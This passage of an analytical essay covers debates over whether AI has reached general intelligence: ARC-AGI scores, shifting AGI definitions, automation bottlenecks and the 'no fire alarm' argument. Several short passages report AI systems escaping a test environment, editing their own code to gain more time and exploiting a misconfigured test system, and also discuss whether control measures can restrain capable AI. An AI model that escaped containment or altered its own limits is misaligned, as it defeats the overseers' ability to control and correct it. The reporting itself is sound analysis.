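A surprising pass is some evidence that the test was too easy, but Bayes' rule limits how much. Suppose that before the test she was 95% sure that narrow systems pass 5% of the time, and gave a 5% chance that they pass 80% of the time. After the pass, she should raise that 5% chance to 24%, and her probability for G should rise from 0.1 to 0.53. To lower it to 0.11, she has to learn something about how the machine passed. If she had initially thought the two pass rates equally likely, her probability for G would have risen only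 to 0.19, but then she should have said before the test that a pass might prove little.

In her 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a good example of finding out how a test was passed. Clever Hans was a German horse of the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners he couldn't see and with questioners who didn't know the answer, and Hans failed both times. He had been watching people's faces and stopping when they reacted. Pfungst had shown that the horse wasn't doing arithmetic, so he didn't have to claim that arithmetic takes no intelligence.

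Mitchell also described an AI system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer the questions without seeing the diagrams, because the wording happened to be associated with the right answers. A control with that result justifies raising the score that narrow systems need to pass.

### Dreyfus and Mitchell on steps that lead nowhere

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that every clever program is a step along a continuous road to human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Dreyfus thought that AI kept getting stuck on common sense, the background knowledge of daily life that people use constantly and hardly ever state.

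Mitchell listed this fallacy first of four in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). In the 2026 interview she asked whether AI's successes in mathematics meant that machines were about to take over other fields, or whether they would turn out like the 1997 chess victory, which led to little elsewhere. She also complained of "the tyranny of tasks", a phrase from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. AI researchers divide the world into tasks and test each one, and people then infer that a machine that does the tasks can do the job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists. Ten years later AI systems beat doctors on tests of reading scans, but there is a shortage of radiologists.

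Dreyfus's argument shows that a success need not be a first step, but it can't show that a particular success isn't one. Developers trained language models to predict text, and the same models could also translate, write programs and prove theorems. Mitchell said of the progress since 2021 that she "never would've dreamed it". We can only find out whether an approach will keep producing advances by seeing what the next machines built the same way can do.

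When the interviewer asked what would count as evidence that a machine understands, Mitchell mentioned a philosopher who had distinguished 25 types of understanding, and suggested that deep understanding might mean doing well on many of them at once. She said chatbots will write a coherent short story and then often fail in odd ways when asked about it. People can check that claim on each new model. But she didn't name a test or say how many types would be enough, so a sceptic who borrows her answer could keep adding more.

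### Chollet's test of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a more exact replacement in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may only show how much they gave it. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By that standard, someone who learns an unfamiliar card game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than a program that needs ten million hands, even if the program ends up the better player.

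His test, now known as ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The organisers keep some puzzles private so that nobody can train on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%.

| Version | Early AI scores | Later AI scores | Time to approach human level |
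|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% in 2024 | 87.5% in December 2024 | Five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% for the best competition entry of 2025 | 95.8% in November 2026 | About a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Under 1% in March 2026 | 99.9% in September 2026 | Under six months |

OpenAI's o3 got the high score on the first version using 172 times the computing power it had used to score 75.7%. Chollet called the result surprising and said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would have to change (quoted in Willison, 2024). It was consistent for him to raise his opinion of the machines and then bring out a harder test.

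The third version consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They often learned what a move did but misunderstood the game as a whole. By July the best score was about 30%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Qi Guo's argument that AI is not "a mathematical person" relied on scores in that range, which lasted until September.

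The conditions of the test changed too, in the machines' favour. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official set-up made its model lose track of its earlier reasoning. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with OpenAI's system for preserving its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the surrounding software, or harness. This overstates the harness's role, since the model's score without it was already about twice the best score in July. The new condition also seems fair, because a person who plays a game for an hour remembers what she was thinking.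 The change still counts as moving the goalposts, though it wasn't made by sceptics.

Before the launch, ARC Prize guessed that machines would still need more moves than people, even in games they could finish. It tested about 500 members of the public to get a baseline. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its guess had been wrong.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), written the same month, mentions plans for a new version every year up to the fifth, so the fourth test can't be dismissed as a reaction to a machine passing the third. But if each version is built from tasks that people can do and machines can't, machines will keep falling short for as long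 as any such tasks exist. Chollet gave an end point in 2024, when he wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, defends the series with a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When astronomers found Uranus off its predicted course, they supposed that an unseen planet was pulling it, calculated where the planet should be, and found Neptune. Lakatos called such a programme of research progressive, because the repair led to a new discovery. A degenerating programme makes repairs that only absorb bad news. On this view, each ARC-AGI version is progressive because it names a further ability and predicts that current machines lack it.

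That is a fair description, but making a new prediction is not enough. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune, also proposed an unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found that planet. Each ARC-AGI version exposed a real weakness, though each weakness lasted a shorter time than the one before. After three versions, we should expect the next to expose another weakness, but we shouldn't expect it to last long.

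*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for these tests around a freely available language model. Its agents test hypotheses about a game's rules and keep files of what they have confirmed and ruled out. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open, another freely available model, scored 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's own tests. The models and conditions differ, but a gap that large suggests that engineering aimed at the test can account for much of the score. Chollet had hoped to prevent this, and it is evidence for giving ARC-AGI-3 less weight.

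### When no achievement would count

A sceptic who can always find a narrow way a machine could have passed a test never has to credit the machine with anything. In the formula, she raises the pass rate for narrow systems to 90% after every success, so the probability stays at 0.1 however many tests the machine passes. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) object to hypotheses that are revised after each success so that they always predict failure just beyond it.

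The excuses for dismissing each passed test may be reasonable individually but not together. Suppose that one system passes five tests in unrelated fields. A specialised program might pass the test in its own field 80% of the time, and a general system might pass each test 90% of the time, so passes by five different programs are almost no evidence of generality. But a chess program can't write a sonnet. If a narrow system would pass all five tests only 1% of the time, and a general one 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), then passing all five raises the probability that the system is general from 0.1 to 0.87.

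That 1% is hard to estimate for chatbots, because their training material may cover all five fields. If this lets a system without general intelligence pass all five tests 20% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.25. Much of the disagreement over whether current systems are generally intelligent depends on this number. The best way to estimate it is to use unpublished puzzles and altered versions of familiar problems, because a system that relies on having seen the material should do much worse on them.

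### Changing definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition acquired legal force because Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* recounts that in December 2024 the news site The Information reported a 2023 agreement under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

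Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A program that only placed advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a machine that could do anybody's job might earn little if rivals sold equivalent machines. The profit condition made AGI easier to establish in court but harder to reach, for reasons unrelated to what machines can do.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. On 27 April 2026 the two companies, which had the most money at stake in a definition of AGI, stopped using one. They announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the AGI clause.

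Two months earlier, Chen and colleagues had argued in *Nature* that AGI was already here. They used a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson, writing for their university, describes the three levels of evidence they considered: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad mathematics, and revolutionary discovery. They held that language models had reached the first two, and that few people ever reach the third. They also thought critics asked too much in demanding perfect reliability or instant learning, since no individual person has either.

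In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by human abilities but then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. They had loosened their definition at the point where machines would have failed it.

Tim Maudlin defended looking at how a machine produces its answers. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but if she knew that people were making convincing imitations, she would be right to look harder. Maudlin rightly calls this "proper confirmation-theoretic reasoning", because imitations make appearance weaker evidence, just as passing a test is weaker evidence when narrow systems such as chess programs can pass it too. But when another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself, he answered, "No, of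 course not." Since only evidence about the machine's workings could meet his standard, he needs to explain which workings would be enough.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and cite a 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. High scores on known tests don't establish such competence. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, and nobody concluded that pigeons could reason in general.

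Their point about evidence is sound, but parts of their case weakened within the year. They played down AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, partly on the grounds that some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. In July, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks that had been open for decades. They also demand that a system pursue goals of its own, and proving a theorem doesn't show that it does.

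In September, after the release of Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era", though *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that the company made no official declaration. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Google DeepMind has a scale of AGI levels, and *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd) reports that even its 2025 update rated current systems as "emerging" AGI, below "competent".

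The policy researcher Helen Toner, whom gus1365199 quotes, thinks the term "AGI" was more useful when AGI was further away. In 2006 it distinguished an imagined general system from programs that did one thing, such as filtering spam. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so the term no longer refers to one clear kind of system.

### Four questions to ask about a new test

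Anyone who hears that a machine's success doesn't count, because the real test is something else, can ask:

1. **Did anybody state the new criterion before a machine met the old one?** Thurston's 1994 essay on understanding helps the mathematicians here. A late criterion can still be sound, since Pfungst thought of his controls only after Hans had become famous, but it needs independent evidence.
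2. **Does it predict failures elsewhere?** A machine that lacks something important should fail at other things too, and the critic should be able to name some. OpenAI was puzzled by its earlier model's low score on ARC-AGI-3 because the same model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.
3. **Would most people pass?** ARC Prize says that humans can solve all its games. But ten people tried each game, and two successes were enough to include it, according to a passage that brianpeiris quoted on the forum Lemmy. Six or more people solved many of the games, which is still a long way from everyone solving all of them.
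4. **Could anything satisfy it?** The critic should be able to describe a result that would change her mind.

The table applies the questions to four criteria. One is a list of ten tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up at the end of 2024. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten. Three of the tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, so a machine that did the other seven would still need one of these to reach eight.

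| Criterion | Stated in advance? | Predicts failures elsewhere? | Would most people pass? | Could anything satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Not reliably | Many of the games, but not all | Yes, and Astra came within 0.1 points |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Yes | Not yet known | No | Yes |
| $100 billion for investors | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Jefferson's sonnet written from felt emotion | Yes | No | They have the feelings, if not the sonnet | Nothing that anyone knows how to observe |

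The fourth question matters most. Jefferson may have been right that a machine without feelings doesn't equal a brain. But if no observation could show that a machine had met his condition, then saying that it hasn't is not a finding about the machine.

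## Whether the effects would be as ordinary as the feeling

A machine could pass every test anybody devised and still change little for years if hospitals, factories and offices were slow to reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor based their case for gradual effects on such delays in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Later that year the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects a much more sudden change, published a detailed reply. The two sides then wrote a joint statement and found they agreed about the next few years but not about what would follow.

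### Why a good model can take decades to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the methods researchers invent, such as language models, from the applications companies build with them and the adoption of those applications by people and organisations. This adoption then spreads through society, a process called diffusion. Methods can improve greatly within a year, but the later stages depend on people changing how they work. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast the methods improve.

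Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from installing it in their existing factories. The large gains came after they made changes that a better motor couldn't have made for them: they redesigned their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

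AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly repeating the doctor's diagnosis. A hospital that has been through this will be slow to trust the next tool, and regulators give it further reasons to wait.

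Narayanan and Kapoor also explain moving goalposts economically. Once a machine can do a task, the task becomes cheap and people shift to work that machines can't do. If AGI means a machine that can do all economically valuable work, its arrival keeps being delayed because automation changes which work is valuable. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith or feeling threatened.

The argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In September 2025, after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* said that readers shouldn't accept its view because of a weak release or reject it because of a breakthrough. That is consistent, but it leaves only effects on jobs, output and accidents as evidence, and those appear late. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with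 earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first.

### How fast AI is spreading

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A hospital needs a contract, a committee and a training course to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot between patients.

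The group's forecast also depends mainly on AI being adopted by AI companies, the government and the armed forces. If those three adopt it quickly, a hospital that takes thirty years to do so will make little difference to the outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing deployment from diffusion, since hundreds of millions of people can receive a new feature on the same day without using it for anything important. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

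The 76% and the 12% come from different questions, and each side uses the one that suits it. Hours of use for each kind of task would be better evidence than either. The closest to this is an August 2024 study in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The newsletter was less persuasive when it played down ChatGPT's growth by citing a year when its users only doubled, from 100 million to 200 million. A month after the newsletter made that argument, ChatGPT had over 800 million users.

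Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI adoption feels faster than earlier waves did. They first attributed this to a bias that makes current changes seem bigger than those we have got used to, but later decided that the bias was only part of the explanation. In the 1990s people usually had years to learn about the internet before they could afford a computer. Now each new AI feature reaches everybody at once, and each person has to decide whether to use it. On this account the feeling exaggerates the effects. Sterling, Kelly and Altman describe the opposite error, in which the feeling understates them, so anyone who judges the size of the change by how it feels could be wrong in either direction.

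### Whether people would stay in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. To control these systems, they prefer methods that engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs, and giving each program access only to what its job requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose business to a less careful rival. They think companies will mostly adopt these controls without being forced to, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes.

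Their confidence depends on comparing AI working alone with people working with AI. They concede that in chess a person adds almost nothing to the machine, but they think few real tasks are like that. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Much of what happens in politics is unpredictable, so good forecasters may already be near the limit of what is possible.

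The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. Amateur forecasters identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock outperformed professional pundits, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these gains came from better tools and training, which is what they mean by human ability. The two sides therefore disagree about how many kinds of work will turn out to be like chess, which a general argument can't settle.

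They also disagree about how long control will last. The AI Futures Project thinks control is useful for systems near the human level, because it gives people more time, but doubts that it would restrain a system much more capable than its overseers. Similarly, a good password protects an email account from a spammer but not from a national intelligence service. Intelligence services therefore also check whether their staff are loyal. The equivalent for AI is alignment, which means training a system to have the goals its developers intend.

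Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026, which is evidence that control is difficult even for a company with strong reasons to get it right. The escape doesn't show that control must fail, because a single test environment lacks the layers of protection that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Both sides had already agreed, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems shouldn't control anything critical.

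### What happens when AI improves AI

In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the machine, where a better design can't remove them. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of improvement required more driving on real roads, and safety limited how much driving companies could do.

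The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. So self-driving cars were held back by how little they learned from each hour on the road, which a better learning method could fix. This argument works for driving, but not for everything. Finding out whether a drug causes harm after five years takes at least five years, however much researchers learn from each patient.

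The joint statement narrowed the dispute. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before that point, because when it automates one part of a job or of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed. They doubt that a system could reach that level in a laboratory, without long experience of the real world.

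Their view has since become more openly conditional. In 2025 they said that it held even if AI learned to improve itself, and admitted only in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that self-improvement was the kind of break that could end the framework's usefulness. He still maintained that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

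### Why the last tenth of the work matters most

The idea that one part of a job can hold up the rest has a simple formula, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about running programs on many processors made famous. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does a share *p* of the work instantly. The rest still takes 100(1 − p) hours, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

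1/(1 − p).

Automating half of the work makes the project twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% a hundred times. If AI does its share *s* times as fast instead of instantly, the factor is

1/[(1 − p) + p/s].

With *p* at 0.9 and *s* at 10, the project goes only 5.3 times as fast.

Now suppose that AI takes over another tenth of the original work every year.

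| Time since the start | Work automated | Hours left of 100 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 90 | 1.1 times |
| 3 years | 30% | 70 | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 8 years | 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 9 years | 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 9.9 years | 99% | 1 | 100 times |

For the first five years, the project speeds up by about 15% a year, which a well-run company might manage anyway. In the eleven months after the ninth anniversary, it goes from ten times its original speed to a hundred times, even though AI improves no faster at the end than at the beginning. Someone who watched the first five years and called the effects ordinary would have been right, but would have had no warning of the later acceleration from the project's speed.

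That result depends on AI taking over the last tasks on schedule, and those tasks may be the hardest. If AI instead removed half of the remaining hours every two years, the speed would double every two years and no date would stand out, which is the kind of curve Kelly had in mind. So the shape of the change depends on how difficult the last tenth of the work is, and nobody can infer that from the first half.

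The formula also gives an economic reason to value the remaining tasks. At the start, saving one hour shortens the 100-hour project by 1%. Once AI does 90 of those hours of work instantly, saving one of the other ten shortens the project by 10%. An employer should then pay much more for somebody who does that work well, even if the work seemed minor before. This value comes from scarcity, so it doesn't show that the task expresses something essential about being human, and it disappears once a machine can do the task too. Wages won't necessarily rise, because everyone whose old work has gone may be competing for the same ten hours.

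### Weak links in a whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the American economy. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Modern desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that we are not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

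In their model, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = [Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The α's are weights that say how much each task matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, so that every task is essential and unlimited amounts of some still leave total output finite. If σ is exactly one half, the formula becomes

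Y = 1/Σ(αᵢ/Yᵢ).

Every task starts at 1, and the weights add up to 1. If tasks with a combined weight *p* become unlimited while the rest stay the same, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p), just as in the project. In an economy where software has a weight of 2%, unlimited free software would make people only about 2% richer. The gain would be larger if the programmers then moved to other tasks.

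A small change in σ makes a large difference to output. For other values below one, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − p) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Making half of the tasks unlimited doubles output when σ is 0.5, but raises it sixteenfold when σ is 0.8 and by only 26% when σ is 0.25. Economists have to estimate σ from the past, when machines replaced people at only some tasks, and σ may be different for machines that can do most tasks.

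Jones and Tonetti found that most past productivity growth came from machines taking over new tasks. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as quickly. The figure is less reliable than it looks, because they used ChatGPT's research tool to measure which tasks businesses had automated, a step they call heroic.

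They then ran the model forward in two ways. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases growth accelerates slowly at first, and the explosion comes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The model therefore predicts ordinary growth figures for the 2020s in either case, so we can't use them to tell which one we are in.

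Many economists expect AI to have only modest effects on growth for now. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) draws that conclusion from Jones's work, while accepting that AI will keep improving very rapidly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints on growth.

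After hearing Jones speak, the blogger Bayesian Investor objected in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even the fastest of Jones's main scenarios, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, assumes that automation comes too late. The blogger expects growth of at least 30%. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. At 13% a year, output would double in under six years, and at 30% in less than three. Nobody has lived in a large economy growing that fast, so no historical study of adaptation covers growth at those rates.

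Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits, because breaking one link ruins a chain, while improving one does little to strengthen it. If a machine were superhuman only at programming, other tasks would still limit most of the economy, but the machine could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. The harm from advanced AI could therefore arrive while its economic effects still looked ordinary.

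### What 2026 has shown so far

Large effects should appear first in programming, where people adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula gives a *p* of about 0.36, so coding would be a little over a third of the work of releasing software. Making coding instant would raise releases by about 56%. This estimate is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and more activity is not quite the same as faster work, but the gap between activity and releases is too large to dismiss.

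The AI companies' own figures have the same pattern. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. A 45-fold increase in one input therefore accompanied roughly a doubling in the pace of advance, though the periods don't match exactly and some of the extra code may not be worth much.

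That doubling is large, and AI's share of the work is growing. Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If AI did that 26% instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At a pace of 25 points every six months, the share would pass 50% in early 2027 and 90% by the end of that year. Six months of a company's ratings of itself is too little evidence for a forecast, but at this pace the schedule in the table above would run several times faster.

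Judging by OpenAI's figures, such a schedule might slip on the kinds of work that AI agents still usually fail. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers probably don't hand over tasks they expect the agents to fail, so the share of all their work that agents could complete would be lower.

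Another obstacle is work that can't be checked automatically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with verifiable answers. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The year's mathematical proofs fit this account, because a computer can check a proof. The result only covers agents from mid-2026, though, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

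Employment figures still look ordinary. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. Goldman Sachs, as *Fortune* reported, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. So far, building data centres seems to have created more jobs than companies say they have cut because of AI. But the layoff count leaves out people who were never hired, and companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

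The joint statement of November 2025 gives a better check because both sides made predictions in it. They thought AI might match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. A model came within 0.1 points of a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. Both sides also expected the world to look basically the same in early 2029, with humans still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. They have so far been right about daily life, and humans still do most jobs. But they underestimated AI's abilities. If mathematics counts as science, AI was making discoveries from single prompts within a year of the statement.

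According to a commenter's summary in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI launched agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's accounts, *Fortune* reported. Whether they "work" in his sense depends on how often they fail at ordinary errands. The joint statement's example was booking a flight to Paris without ending up with a ticket to London. Narayanan is better placed than most to measure how often they fail, and the period he named is almost over.

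### Why there may be no fire alarm

If effects can stay small until the last bottlenecks are gone, people who wait for large effects before preparing may have very little time left. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no earlier event will prompt them to act.

He began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had people answer a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. When people were alone, 75% reported the smoke. In groups of three strangers, someone reported it only 38% of the time, compared with the 98% expected if each person had acted as people do when alone. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of the real participants reported it. Each person saw that the others looked calm and took this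 as evidence that nothing was wrong.

People can see smoke without a fire alarm, but Yudkowsky argues that the alarm lets them leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought AI would produce plenty of warning signs but never a shared signal that made it acceptable to react. Experts wouldn't provide one either, since even people close to a breakthrough often think it is far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew.

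The comparison with the smoke-filled room is imperfect. The people in the room had a few minutes and said little to one another, whereas the public has argued about AI for years. American polls show widespread worry, which people express openly. Yudkowsky's argument fits governments and companies better than the public, because each can see that its rivals are carrying on.

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's reply, described how warning signs can pass with little notice. He recalled that around 2010 it seemed easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to its users, try to edit its own code, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done versions of all these things. One system meant to write scientific papers had changed its own code to give itself more time. An OpenAI model, given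 a broken hacking exercise, got around the fault through a badly configured part of the test system. Neither incident did any harm, both had dull technical explanations, and few people outside the field noticed.

This resembles the AI effect, except that people revise what they count as dangerous rather than what they count as intelligent. A behaviour sounds alarming in the abstract, but once a weak system does it for a boring reason, people stop finding it alarming. A harmless first case could mean that they had misjudged the behaviour and are right to relax, or that it is as dangerous as they first thought, but only in a system capable enough to cause harm with it.

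A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about as clear a sign as anyone could have named beforehand, because mathematicians had long agreed on exactly what had to be proved. When AI produced one, nobody had to argue for long about whether it had happened. But no government or major AI company seems to have said in advance what it would do if AI proved the hypothesis, so the proof changed people's forecasts without obliging anyone to act.

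### When calm is correct

Ignoring an alarm is sensible if most alarms are false. In 1910 newspapers reported that the Earth would pass through the tail of Halley's Comet, which contained a poisonous gas. Some people sealed their windows, but nothing happened. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people expected AI to be used soon to manipulate elections on a large scale, and that this had not happened by September 2025.

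In March 2020, in a passage the AI Futures Project quotes, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of cases and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that most of the world, most of the time, doesn't change very quickly, so they expected something to stop the spread. Cowen pointed out that base-raters often forecast better than experts, but this time the growthers were right.

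One pandemic and one comet can't settle which habit is better, because each side can list its successes. It makes more sense to compare costs. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss from ignoring a real one, and C the cost of responding. Responding is worthwhile if

qL > C.

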